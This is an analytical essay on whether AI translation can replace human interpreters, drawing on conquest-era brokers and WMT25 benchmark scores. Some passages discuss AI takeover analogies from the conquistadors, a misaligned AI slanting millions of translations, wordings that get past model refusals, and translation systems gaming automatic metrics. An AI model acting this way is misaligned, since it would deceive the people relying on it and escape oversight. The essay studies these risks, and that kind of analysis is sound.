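# Machine translation and cultural fluency as a replacement for human language brokers

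## What language brokers did, and the argument that machines can replace them

A language broker translates between an outsider and a local society, and also explains, advises, persuades or vouches. Traders, missionaries, colonial officials and invading armies all relied on them. An outsider here is any party that seeks influence in a society without having grown up in its language and customs, such as a foreign state, a company, a criminal group, or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend). AI models can now translate between many languages and answer questions about local customs, which raises the question of how much of the broker's work still needs a person, and whether an outsider who cannot find a willing broker is still at a disadvantage.

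### The interpreters of 1519

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, none of whom spoke Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica (the people usually called Aztecs) and of several of their rivals. He found Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya since a shipwreck in 1511 and had learned Yucatec Maya. Aguilar could interpret along the Maya coast, but he could not understand the emissaries whom the Mexica ruler Moctezuma sent to inspect the Spaniards at San Juan de Ulúa, further west.

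One woman already in the Spanish camp spoke both Nahuatl and Maya. She came from a Nahuatl-speaking region and had learned Maya as a slave. The defeated Maya had given her to the Spaniards, along with nineteen other enslaved women, after a battle in Tabasco. The Spaniards baptised her Marina. Fitch (2004), in teaching materials for the American Historical Association, explains that Nahuatl speakers turned the r into an l and added the respectful ending -tzin, which gave Malintzin, and that the Spaniards heard this as Malinche.

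From then on messages travelled by relay. Cortés spoke Spanish to Aguilar, Aguilar spoke Maya to Malintzin, Malintzin spoke Nahuatl to the emissaries, and the answer came back the same way. Neither interpreter knew Totonac, so talks with the Totonacs, a coastal people under Mexica rule, added a fourth language, and the Totonacs had to supply their own Nahuatl speakers. *Doña Marina/La Malinche* (Valdeón, 2013), a review of what historians know about Malintzin, quotes the linguist Frances Karttunen marvelling that any communication got through. Malintzin soon learned Spanish, and Fitch writes that she then replaced Aguilar as chief interpreter.

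### Where translation ended

In November 1519 Cortés was Moctezuma's guest in Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital, and decided to take his host prisoner. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, tells the story in his memoir (available in English translation on Project Gutenberg). Cortés went to the palace with five officers and both interpreters and told Moctezuma to move quietly into the Spanish quarters or die. Moctezuma argued for more than half an hour. Then one of the officers, Juan Velázquez, lost patience and shouted at Cortés in Spanish. He said Cortés should tell Moctezuma to come at once or be cut down, because the Spaniards would lose their own lives unless they showed resolve.

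Moctezuma heard the tone but did not understand the words, so he asked Malintzin what Velázquez had said. Díaz does not record whether Aguilar first put the words into Maya for her or whether she already followed the Spanish. Either way, she changed the message when she put it into Nahuatl. She asked permission to offer advice, then advised him to go. She kept the threat that they would kill him on the spot if he refused. She left out the Spaniards' fear for their own lives, the one part of the outburst that Moctezuma might have used against them. She also added an assurance that they would treat him as a great king deserves. Cortés had promised something similar earlier, but Velázquez had not.

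Moctezuma offered his son and two daughters as hostages in his place. Cortés refused, and after more argument the king went with the Spaniards. The interpreter, asked to translate one shouted sentence, had also given advice and a warning that led to the bargaining, and Díaz mentions no instruction from Cortés about any of it. Aguilar did similar work soon afterwards, this time on Cortés's orders. He told the captive king, as if in confidence, that the officers would block his release even if Cortés agreed to it, while Cortés pretended to know nothing.

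The exact wording may not be accurate. Díaz wrote about thirty years after the events, partly in reply to other people's published accounts, and he does not list himself among the party that entered the palace. Fitch notes that Cortés mentions his interpreter only twice in his letters. But Nahua sources also give her a large part. One chapter of the Florentine Codex, which the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua colleagues later in the century, describes her giving orders from the palace roof and never mentions Cortés by name.

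### Seven functions

It helps to split the broker's role into seven functions, since a machine may manage some of them and not others.

*Text translation* converts writing from one language into another. It played little part in 1519 because the Mexica kept their records in pictures, and people who brought lawsuits to Moctezuma explained them with drawings on cloth. Modern outsiders usually start with text translation, for contracts, laws, news and messages. *Live interpreting* does the same for speech while the speakers wait, and this was the relay's job.

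*Cultural adaptation* means fitting a message to the listener's manners and assumptions, and using those same manners and assumptions to interpret what the listener says. Moctezuma's speech welcoming Cortés is a famous example. In the Nahuatl text of Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16*, he tells Cortés that he has come to sit on a seat of authority that Moctezuma has been keeping for him. Taken literally, this is an abdication, and Cortés presented it as one. Historians now mostly read it as courtesy. Nahua nobles addressed important visitors in "lordly speech", a register full of indirection and self-abasement that even native speakers had to study. Malintzin apparently understood it, but nobody knows how much of this she managed to explain to Cortés.

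*Local knowledge* is knowing what is going on and why. *Diaz del Castillo Reports on Usefulness of Dona Marina*, reprinted by the American Historical Association, gives an example. The Spaniards were staying with a friendly chief when some strangers arrived and the local leaders became visibly frightened. Cortés asked his interpreters why, and Malintzin told him. The chiefs then confirmed that the visitors were Moctezuma's tax collectors, who were demanding twenty people for sacrifice because the town had received the Spaniards without permission. Cortés needed an explanation of what he was seeing rather than a translation, since nobody had yet addressed him. Once he understood the situation, he could offer the chiefs protection, which made a resentful province a potential ally.

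*Persuasion* means changing what somebody does, and *vouching* means staking one's own reputation on a stranger's good conduct. Malintzin did both when she spoke in the palace. Her assurance that the Spaniards would honour Moctezuma proved false. Cortés later burned several of Moctezuma's generals alive in front of the palace and kept the king in chains while they died.

*Physical presence* is the plainest of the seven. People can see a broker, approach her and tell her things. Local people even called Cortés "Malinche", after Malintzin, the interpreter at his side. Díaz gives a disputed example from the city of Cholula, where he says a nobleman's wife sought Malintzin out, offered her a safe home and a marriage, and in doing so revealed a plot to massacre the Spaniards. Valdeón collects the doubts about this story. In his own letter, Cortés relies mostly on warnings from his allies and mentions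 the interpreter only in passing, and the historian Ross Hassig thinks the story was most likely invented to justify the massacre that the Spaniards then carried out.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that machines have removed the need for brokers runs as follows.

1. Outsiders who wanted to trade with, govern or conquer a society needed local language brokers.
2. That need limited what outsiders could do.
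3. Current AI models perform the brokers' functions well enough for the outsider's purpose.
4. If a function is left over, the outsider can skip it, or obtain it from people who do not know or share the outsider's aims.

The conclusion is that the need for brokers no longer limits outsiders.

Díaz supports the first premise without reservation. He wrote that the Spaniards could not have understood the language of Mexico without Doña Marina. The historian Inga Clendinnen, however, argued that the most important exchanges between Cortés and Moctezuma took place through gifts and gestures, which would make the interpreters less essential than Díaz believed. But Cortés arranged several alliances against third parties, which seems hard to do with gestures.

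The second premise also fits the case. Cortés got his interpreters through a shipwreck and a gift of slaves, and he could not have ordered replacements. A broker could also refuse to help, or distort a message. Both sides faced this limit. The historians Burkholder and Lyman, whom Valdeón cites, point out that Moctezuma's emissaries had to depend on the Spaniards' interpreters, which gave Cortés a large political advantage.

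The third premise depends on how language models work. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text. The training text comes from many languages, and the model uses the same numbers for all of them. A model that has learned from English how sentences about debts or funerals tend to continue can reuse much of that when it predicts Turkish, so words and phrases with similar uses end up with similar internal representations across languages. The training text also includes many sources that pair two languages directly, such as dictionaries, subtitles and bilingual websites. When a user asks for a translation, the model continues the text in the target language, based on the meaning of the original.

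Older translation software commonly needed a separately trained system for each direction of translation, so 100 languages required 9,900 systems (100 × 99). Developers often avoided this by translating through English, as Cortés's interpreters did through Maya. One multilingual model covers all the directions, though it does worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech to learn from. The same model can also explain a custom, suggest a politer wording or draft a reply, which earlier translation software could not do. The argument for replacing brokers therefore covers the kind of advice Malintzin gave as well as translation.

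The fourth premise has a precedent in the conquest. The people of Tlaxcala, a state at war with the Mexica, gave Cortés warriors, shelter and intelligence because they wanted their enemy beaten. They did not want to live under Spanish rule, but the Spanish eventually imposed it, in breach of their treaties with Tlaxcala. An outsider can therefore get help from local people who would reject its real aim. But Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans in 1519 through two brokers, Malintzin and Aguilar. The modern version of the premise is that a machine can do the recruiting, and that a courier, a lawyer or an advertising agency will carry out a small task without asking about the larger plan.

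The conclusion fails if even one of the seven functions is essential and neither a machine nor unwitting helpers can perform it, because the outsider then still needs a broker. Which function that is may depend on the outsider. A company can advertise openly for local staff, so it can get vouching and presence mainly by paying wages. A criminal group has to hide its purpose from the people it hires. A misaligned AI would have to do the same, and because it has no body, it would depend on people, or on machines it controls, for presence.

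### The conquistadors in writing on AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo uses the same history in his essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), to argue that an AI might not need godlike technology, or more power than everyone else combined, to seize control of the world. He gives three examples. Cortés brought down an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

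Kokotajlo argues that better weapons explain only part of the invaders' success, because the advantage they gave was modest, and that the rest came from strategic and diplomatic skill gained in earlier conquests. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had around 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover might look less like robots fighting humans and more like one human faction, with AI advisers, defeating the others, until the advisers are the real rulers. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Kokotajlo was not a historian and wrote in the essay that the cases prove nothing about AI, though they may be suggestive.

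Commenters' first objection was about disease. Matthew Barnett argued that Old World epidemics, especially smallpox, had wrecked American societies, and that technology and cunning mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo replied that no plague helped Albuquerque. He added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. The dispute matters less for brokers than for the wider analogy, because Malintzin had interpreted for the first alliances and the seizure of Moctezuma months before the epidemic. By the essay's chronology, smallpox swept through Mexico after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan in 1520.

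Another objection is that the Spaniards' allies already had their own reasons to fight. In the discussion under the talk, a commenter cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that Mexico held many mutually hostile peoples who were looking for allies against the strongest local power. On this reading, the Spaniards needed less skill at persuasion than Kokotajlo credits them with. The same commenter noted that after the conquest the Spaniards did not speak the local languages, worked through local elites and took over the existing systems of tribute and labour. If anything, they needed intermediaries more after the war than during it.

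The essay also never mentions interpreters. Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors made shrewd diplomatic choices "despite not knowing the local culture or history", and credits their experience. But Malintzin told Cortés what the commotion in the Totonac town was about and chose the words in the palace, so some of the skill that the essay assigns to the invaders was hers. To show that technology was not the whole explanation, Kokotajlo imagines 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training in its use. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have had much better local knowledge than Cortés did. That seems right, but it leaves open the opposite case of 500 Spaniards without Malintzin, on which Díaz had a firm opinion.

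If the conquistadors succeeded partly because of a local woman's advice, which the essay leaves out, an outsider without such an adviser is weaker than the essay implies. But if an AI model can supply what she did, every outsider with access to one starts with help that Cortés had to find by luck.

### Good enough for the purpose

The third premise says "well enough", which is a lower standard than "as well as the best human". Cortés's own interpreters fell far short of the higher standard. If each translator in the Totonac relay had preserved 90% of the meaning (an invented figure) and their errors were independent, three translations in a row would have preserved 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A modern court would not accept an interpreter who lost a quarter of the testimony, but the relay was good enough for the Spaniards to learn that Moctezuma had enemies and to ally with some of them.

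The standard for interpreting depends on its purpose. Cortés's speeches on Christian doctrine went through the same interpreters as his offers of alliance, and the historian Salvador de Madariaga doubted that listeners in Tlaxcala could have made sense of the virginity of Mary even with an accurate translation. That would be a failure for a missionary, but it hardly mattered to Cortés, because the Tlaxcalans fought beside him anyway. A misreading of Moctezuma's welcome even suited him, since he could report it to the Spanish king as a speech of submission.

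The consequences of a mistake also matter. A criminal group that sends a million fraudulent messages can get away with clumsy ones, because it profits if a handful of people reply. A state negotiating a ceasefire may have only one chance to get a sentence right. A machine could be better than most human interpreters on average and still not be good enough for that state, if its rare errors are serious and nobody in the room can catch them. A fair comparison also considers the help that the outsider could actually get. Often that is a mediocre interpreter or none, as when Cortés's interpreter, Aguilar, could not understand Moctezuma's emissaries.

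## Why dependence on an interpreter gave the interpreter power

The second premise of the argument was that the need for brokers limited what outsiders could do. The limit comes from what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ, and cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. Interpreting is a severe case because the principal can hear every word and still not know what the interpreter said, whereas someone who hires a builder can inspect the wall.

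*El destino del Tahuantinsuyo en manos de un intérprete* (Ferreiro Vázquez, 2013) compares the Spanish chronicles of the conquest of Peru and quotes a soldier's account of a visit to the Inca ruler Atahualpa in November 1532. Hernando Pizarro, whose brother Francisco led the expedition, got tired of waiting outside Atahualpa's quarters and ordered the interpreter to tell "the dog" to come out at once. Pizarro could not have noticed if the interpreter had left out the insult. Historians also have trouble judging how accurately interpreters translated. Díaz admired Malintzin's interpreting, but *Fictionalising interpreters* (Ríos Castaño) points out that Díaz spoke no Nahuatl and may have had nobody reliable to check it for him.

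Threats of punishment do not solve the problem, because they work only if the principal can catch the agent. A fine of 100 gold pieces that an interpreter has a 1% chance of paying costs him, on average, one gold piece.

A broker's power had four sources. When interpreters were *scarce*, an outsider could not easily replace one. A broker *controlled the channel* when everything the two sides said to each other went through that one person, even if the town was full of other interpreters. The broker also had *private knowledge* of the place and did not have to share it. Finally, a broker could *refuse, leak or change sides*.

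### Cajamarca

Outsiders at first dealt with the scarcity of interpreters by kidnapping people to train. Columbus had brought an official interpreter, Luis de Torres, who spoke Hebrew, Chaldean and Arabic. When these languages proved useless in the Caribbean, Columbus seized local people to learn Spanish. Pizarro's expeditions did much the same on the Pacific coast of South America. *El intérprete Felipillo entre incas y conquistadores* (Plötz, 2016) describes a systematic effort to collect boys as future interpreters, by force or otherwise. The most famous was Felipillo, whom Pizarro took to Spain, and there were at least three others, Martinillo, Francisquillo and Juan.

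The boys came from the edge of the Inca empire, and Plötz thinks their origins affected their attitude to its rulers. But according to the chronicler Juan de Betanzos, Atahualpa said "Then he is mine" when he asked an informant where the Spaniards' interpreter came from and heard that it was one of his own provinces.

On 16 November 1532, in the square at Cajamarca, the friar Vicente de Valverde told Atahualpa through an interpreter to accept Christianity and the authority of the Spanish king. Atahualpa asked for the friar's book and, in most accounts, threw it down. The Spaniards then ambushed and captured him.

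The chroniclers do not agree on who was interpreting. Pedro Pizarro and Miguel de Estete, who were both on the expedition, name Martinillo. Garcilaso de la Vega and Antonio de Herrera, who wrote later, name Felipillo. (Plötz says Estete is the only one to mention Martinillo in this scene, but Ferreiro Vázquez quotes Pedro Pizarro naming him as well.)

They also disagree about what went wrong. Garcilaso, the son of an Inca princess and a Spanish officer, blamed ignorance. He wrote that Felipillo had learned bad Quechua in Túmbez and bad Spanish from swearing soldiers, and that he explained the God who is three and one by adding the numbers to make four. Garcilaso also admitted that Quechua had no words for the Trinity, so a better interpreter might have failed too. In Betanzos's version, the interpreter told Atahualpa that the friar and Pizarro were both sons of the Sun and that the Sun wanted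 him to obey. Plötz reads this as a deliberate adaptation to the listener's religion. The Spaniards in the square therefore had no way to tell whether the interpreter was making a mistake, lying or skilfully adapting the message to Inca culture.

The charge of malice against Felipillo comes mainly from the months that followed, when Atahualpa was a prisoner. Several chroniclers say that Felipillo wanted one of Atahualpa's wives, so he invented a story about an Inca army on its way to free him. Betanzos writes that Pizarro checked the story by asking Atahualpa, who denied it, and then another interpreter, who said Felipillo had made it up, but the Spaniards executed Atahualpa anyway.

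If Betanzos is right, Pizarro had a second opinion and it made no difference. Plötz describes a faction around Valverde that wanted the Inca leadership dead, while Hernando Pizarro wanted to send Atahualpa to Spain or Cuzco. A lying interpreter could have helped that faction, but he could hardly have created it. He was also convenient to blame afterwards. In Peru today, "Felipillo" is an insult for a traitor. Plötz adds that Betanzos, who compiled a small Quechua dictionary, was in some sense a competitor of the interpreters he accused.

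### Plymouth

Tisquantum, better known as Squanto, had much more power over the people he interpreted for. The historian Andrew Lipman says in *Dr. Andrew Lipman on His Book, Squanto* (Congregational Library & Archives, 2024) that explorers took more than 50 men like him to serve as interpreters. Two earlier captives had got home by telling the English there was gold in southern New England. The rumour helped bring John Smith to the coast in 1614, and Smith's second-in-command, Thomas Hunt, kidnapped Tisquantum there and sold him in Spain. Tisquantum learned English in London and returned in 1619 to find that an epidemic had emptied his village, Patuxet. The next year the Mayflower colonists built Plymouth on the site.

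Squanto helped the colonists negotiate peace with Massasoit, the leading Wampanoag chief, showed them how to grow maize and guided their trading trips. In *Tales of Squanto*, extracts from his history of the colony, Governor William Bradford writes that none of the colonists had seen a beaver skin before Squanto told them about the trade. Squanto knew things about each side that the other did not, and he used that knowledge to profit from both. He told other Wampanoag that he could have the English make war or peace as he chose, and that the English kept the plague buried in the ground, when they had actually buried gunpowder. People brought him gifts to keep them safe.

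In the spring of 1622, an expedition had just left Plymouth by boat when one of Tisquantum's relatives ran up with blood on his face and said that Massasoit was about to attack. The colonists fired cannon to call the boat back. Hobbamock, a Wampanoag warrior who also lived with them, said the story was false. His wife went to Massasoit's village on a pretext and found everything quiet, so Bradford did not have to choose between the two men's word. The colonists concluded that Tisquantum had staged the alarm to start a war.

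Massasoit demanded Tisquantum's execution, and the peace treaty apparently gave him the right to it. Bradford agreed that Tisquantum deserved to die but asked Massasoit to spare him, partly because the English could not make themselves understood without him. When Massasoit's men came back with a knife and an offer of beaver skins, Bradford was close to giving in. Then a strange boat appeared offshore, Bradford put off the decision until he knew whose it was, and the messengers left in a rage. Tisquantum's usefulness delayed his execution, but it might not have saved him without the boat.

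Bradford seemed to favour one of the two rivals while the colony's captain, Myles Standish, favoured the other, "by which they had better intelligence and made them both more diligent". This was a better remedy than trust, and a textbook one, since it gave each agent a reason to expose the other.

When Tisquantum died of a fever that November, the colonists gave up on trading further south, though bad weather and doubts about the ship's master also contributed to the decision. They still bought maize at places they could reach without him, so his death limited their trade but did not end it.

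The evidence about Tisquantum is thin and comes mostly from Bradford and another colonist, Edward Winslow. Lipman disputes the old picture of him as a lonely schemer, arguing that he had surviving relatives and friends who camped across the brook from Plymouth in the summer of 1621, and that he was trying to bring Patuxet back with the English as useful neighbours. This account gives him better motives but does not make him a safer agent for Bradford, because the colonists had no plan to restore Patuxet.

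### Dragomans and the boys sent to replace them

Foreign embassies in Istanbul depended for centuries on interpreters called dragomans. Pollock (2023), in a review of the historian Natalie Rothman's book about them, notes that some belonged to dragoman dynasties. The Ottoman government had its own dragomans. Another review, Hamilton's *The Dragoman Renaissance*, begins with an Italian traveller's visit in 1671 to the sultan's Grand Dragoman, Panaiotis Nikousios. The traveller had never met anyone so well informed about world politics. Foreigners' questions to the court went through Nikousios, and his successors, most of them from wealthy Greek families, were effectively deputy foreign ministers.

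The dragomans' influence went beyond single conversations. Rothman's *The Dragoman Renaissance* traces how their work with Ottoman elites shaped what Europeans knew about the empire, which challenges an older, more Eurocentric account of where that knowledge came from. A European government might therefore have judged its dragoman's reports against books that owed a good deal to other dragomans.

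Venice tried to make its interpreters, called dragomans, loyal by raising them in the Venetian residency. Apprentices, many from dragoman families, left their mostly Greek-speaking mothers and lived there for seven years or more. The envoy reported to the Senate on their progress in Turkish, although he usually knew no Turkish. With this training, dragomans could still refuse to work, and in the summer of 1660 they attempted a work stoppage, which failed.

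France went further and sent its own subjects. In 1669 Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, set up a scheme for French boys, known as *jeunes de langues* ("language youths"), to study Turkish and other languages with Capuchin friars in Istanbul and Izmir. A Frenchman with a career in the French service had less reason to fear the sultan when he delivered an unwelcome message than a dragoman who was the sultan's subject. But the boys needed years of training before they were useful, and those who grew up in Istanbul formed ties there too. Sons of established dragoman families later filled many of the places. The scheme changed whose interests the interpreter shared, but an ambassador who didn't know Turkish was no better able to check his work.

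The Ottomans eventually reached the same conclusion about their Greek interpreters. When Greeks rebelled in 1821, the government stopped relying on the old families and created a Translation Office to train its own staff.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan hired thousands of local interpreters, mostly through contractors, because few soldiers spoke Arabic, Dari or Pashto. The army could replace an interpreter more easily than Bradford could replace Tisquantum, but soldiers on patrol could still talk to villagers only through the interpreter who had come with them. Little is known about how often interpreters slanted what villagers said.

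Leaks were a serious worry because interpreters knew routes, faces and sometimes the names of informants. The army screened them, but screening could fail even with people it trusted much more than local hires. Mariam Thompson, an American contract linguist with a top-secret clearance, worked at a special operations base in northern Iraq. She gave details of US informants to a man she believed would pass them to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A US court sentenced her to 23 years in prison in 2021.

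Most interpreters were themselves the ones in danger. Plötz remarks that people in a war are quick to accuse interpreters of collaborating with the enemy, and insurgents in both countries killed them for it. Many wore masks, and some quit when US commanders in Baghdad banned the masks in 2008. Congress offered special visas to interpreters who had served faithfully and could get a recommendation from an American supervisor. Withholding the largest reward until the work is done is a sensible incentive in a principal-agent problem, but it also left interpreters dependent on the principal. Many were still waiting for visas when the Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

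The second premise still holds in these cases, but how much a broker limited an outsider depended on the outsider's aims. Plymouth wanted trade and a lasting peace, which a false rumour could ruin, whereas Pizarro wanted a hostage, and a bad interpreter hardly hindered him.

### Cheap second opinions

Bradford had to rely on a rival interpreter, and on a secret journey by that man's wife, to check one story. An outsider with a phone can now check an interpreter in a major language for almost nothing, either by recording the interpreter and getting a machine translation in seconds or by giving the same document to several models and comparing the results.

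Back-translation is a related check. The outsider has a different system, which has not seen the original message, translate the translation back into the source language, then compares the result with the original. A back-translation of Malintzin's words to Moctezuma would have shown Cortés that she had left out the Spaniards' fear for their lives and added a promise.

Translating a message back into the original language also misses other errors. German has a familiar "you", *du*, and a polite one, *Sie*. Both come back into English as "you", even when the translator chose the insulting one. An idiom translated word for word can come back looking perfect even though it makes no sense to the listener. A language model may also repair a garbled sentence on the way back by inferring the intended meaning.

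Several checks are better than one, provided they fail on different things. Suppose each of three independent checks catches a distortion 60% of the time (these figures are invented). The chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Now suppose all three share a blind spot that covers 10% of cases, perhaps because the models learned a dialect from the same few texts. Every distortion in the blind spot gets through, and the other 90% get through at the old rate, so the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064, or 15.8%. Adding more checks of the same sort cannot bring the figure below 10%. A dishonest interpreter who knows where the blind spot is can get more than 15.8% of his distortions through, because he can put them all there.

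False alarms are the other problem. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 sentences, 10 of them distorted, and each check wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones. With the shared blind spot, the three checks catch about 8 distortions, but they also flag about 141 accurate sentences (990 × (1 − 0.95³)). The outsider cannot read the language, so he may want a human interpreter to go through the roughly 150 flagged sentences.

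A check of this kind would not have caught Tisquantum either, because he made his threats when no colonist was there to hear them. Bradford learned the truth from other Wampanoag. Machine checks weaken a broker's control over conversations the outsider can hear, but do much less about what the broker says elsewhere.

### Dependence on the provider

A human outsider who replaces the interpreter with a model depends on the company that provides it. The provider can raise prices, close an account or, if the model runs on its servers, read the conversation. The model may also mistranslate or describe a dispute in one side's terms, and a user who speaks only one of the languages would find this as hard to notice as Hernando Pizarro did.

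Translation providers are easier to replace than Tisquantum was, at least for major languages. A user can switch between them, or download an open model and run it privately. Running a model privately prevents the provider from cutting off access or reading the messages, but it doesn't fix errors already in the model. For a language with little training data, there may be only one usable model, or several that learned from the same texts.

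If the model is misaligned, the principal-agent problem returns in a worse form, because the software now has interests of its own. While Felipillo could distort only one conversation at a time, a widely used model could slant millions, including both sides of a negotiation in which each party believes it has its own interpreter.

A misaligned AI that is an outsider but speaks the local language well doesn't need an interpreter, so no interpreter can soften its words, sell its plans or demand gifts in its name. It can still misunderstand people, and it lacks a local colleague who might have pointed this out.

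### An interpreter who might have refused

People who do without an interpreter also lose a witness. Betanzos and another chronicler, Alonso Borregán, say that the Spaniards executed Felipillo for trying to start an uprising among the Indians on Diego de Almagro's expedition to Chile. If that is true, the most notorious collaborator in Peru eventually turned on the people he worked for, but too late to help Atahualpa.

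This safeguard was limited, because the chance that any one interpreter would refuse on principle or warn the other side was probably small. Tisquantum used his power mainly to build a following, and the men who invented stories of gold wanted to go home. Outsiders picked willing brokers or frightened others into helping, and the Spaniards reached Cajamarca with interpreters who had lived among them for years.

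But small chances add up in a large operation. If each interpreter has a 5% chance of giving a warning (again an invented figure) and they decide independently, an outsider who needs twenty interpreters faces a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance that at least one of them will. A criminal group that once needed twenty fluent accomplices and now needs none avoids most of that risk. A state or a company avoids less of it, because its officials and employees still know what it is doing.

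Models can refuse too, and providers can look for abuse and report it. But copies of a model don't decide independently, so a wording that gets past one will probably get past the rest, and no provider monitors a group that runs an open model on its own computers. A misaligned AI that speaks for itself would not need an interpreter, so only the people it needed for other parts of the broker's work could still refuse it or warn somebody.

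## How well models translate written text, and in which languages

Text translation is the easiest of the broker's functions to measure, because the same judge can score a professional translation and a machine translation of the same page. People who cannot read the target language have to rely on such scores. The best-known scores come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has held a public competition every year since 2006.

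### How the competition works

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. Research groups and companies entered 36 systems, and the organisers added 24 more, mostly popular language models and online translation services. The systems translated across 30 language pairs, such as English to Czech, and people judged the results for 16 of those pairs.

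The test documents had to be new, because a model's training text may include older ones along with their translations. The organisers took news articles from February 2025, social media threads from March and April, and an amateur story posted online in April. They also used short video clips, which were the hardest material, probably because automatic transcripts are full of mistakes. For news, social media and speech, they kept the documents that a model predicted, from the source text alone, systems would translate worst. The scores therefore probably understate how well the same systems handle an ordinary letter.

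Professional agencies translated the same documents. The organisers entered these human reference translations as an additional system, and the annotators scored them alongside the machine translations without knowing which were human.

For 14 of the 16 language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). An annotator reads a passage of roughly 100 words in context, highlights each error in the translation, marks it as minor or major, and then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. The annotator chooses the score without a formula, but having just marked the errors makes them less likely to score on a vague impression. A system's result is its average score over nearly 400 annotations. The organisers grouped systems that a statistical test could not clearly separate. For the other two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, annotators used a more detailed scheme in which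 a formula converts errors into penalty points.

### Machines and professionals in 2025

The best system was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google. Among the machines, it was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. It matched or beat the human reference in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one. The human references were in the top group for only 6 of those 15. A year earlier, they were in the winning group for 7 of 11 pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024), though some of the languages were different.

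The results varied a great deal between languages:

| English into | Best machine | Its ESA score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |

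Each language had its own annotators, so scores can be compared only within a row. The 94.9 in Bhojpuri, for example, does not mean Gemini writes better Bhojpuri than Russian.

The results for Bhojpuri and Chinese are surprising. The best machine beat the professionals in Bhojpuri, even though the language has little digital text for its some 50 million speakers, who live mainly in northern India and Nepal. It probably helps that Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so a model can reuse much of what it has learned from Hindi. The winner in Chinese, Algharb, was built on a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small enough to run on one good computer. An outsider who doesn't want a provider to read their messages may therefore still be able to get a good translation by running a model themselves.

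Machine translation was also very cheap. The organisers paid about $250 to run the main test set through Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than a million words if each document is counted once for every language it was translated into. At ten cents a word, a human translation of the same material would cost over $100,000.

### How good were the human references?

"Better than the human reference" means better than what one agency delivered for one job. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT references are not necessarily checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel. Different sponsors also hired different agencies for different languages. The Russian reference seems to have been weak. Two language models that the organisers used to check the references gave it the lowest average score of the 13 they scored, and human annotators also ranked it below nine machine systems.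 The weak reference therefore probably explains some of Gemini's 13-point lead in Russian. But many outsiders would get their translations from an ordinary agency, so this may be a fair comparison for them.

The results differed depending on who judged the translations. For six of the language pairs with a human reference, the judges were professional translators or linguists, and the reference was in the top group for five. For the other nine pairs, the judges were mostly bilingual speakers from an online work platform, or linguists, researchers and students at a Czech university, and the reference was in the top group for only one. Professionals may notice mistakes that other readers miss, or they may share the taste of the professionals who wrote the references. The languages and agencies also differed, so this pattern does not prove that the judges caused the difference, but it is a reason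 to doubt that machines had generally overtaken good translators by 2025.

Individual annotators also disagree a lot. When several annotators scored the same English-to-Chinese passages, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for a single translation typically had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Averaging over 400 annotations removes most of the random disagreement, but not the effect of a preference that all the annotators share, such as one for translations that stay close to the original.

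ESA also doesn't reward unusually good writing. A researcher with experience as a translator reviewed 40 of the English-to-Serbian documents for the WMT25 organisers, marking unusually natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. About 4.2% of the words in the human reference were in the passages marked as natural and idiomatic, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini, but Gemini made fewer errors and got a higher overall score. The researcher also found that the official annotators had missed non-existent words and marked good passages as wrong. Flat but correct prose can score well under ESA, which may explain why fiction, surprisingly, got the highest scores in the competition.

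A flat but correct translation is fine for a contract or a news summary. But average scores hide rare bad errors, which matter more to an outsider who cannot spot them. When other language models graded its translations of 5,000 passages from real use, Tencent's largest Hy-MT3 model scored below 60 out of 100 on 2.2% of them. A foreign ministry that used it to translate 500 such passages could expect about 11 bad translations and would not know which they were. The second opinions described earlier would catch some of these.

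### Systems that learn to please the scorer

Human judging is slow, so developers mostly use automatic metrics. Some metrics compare a translation with a human reference. Others are neural networks trained to predict human scores, and many developers now ask a language model to score translations. All of these can be gamed. A system can produce dozens of candidate translations and submit the one the metric scores highest, or a developer can use the metric as the reward during training. The system then learns whatever the metric rewards, including bad translations that the metric wrongly scores highly.

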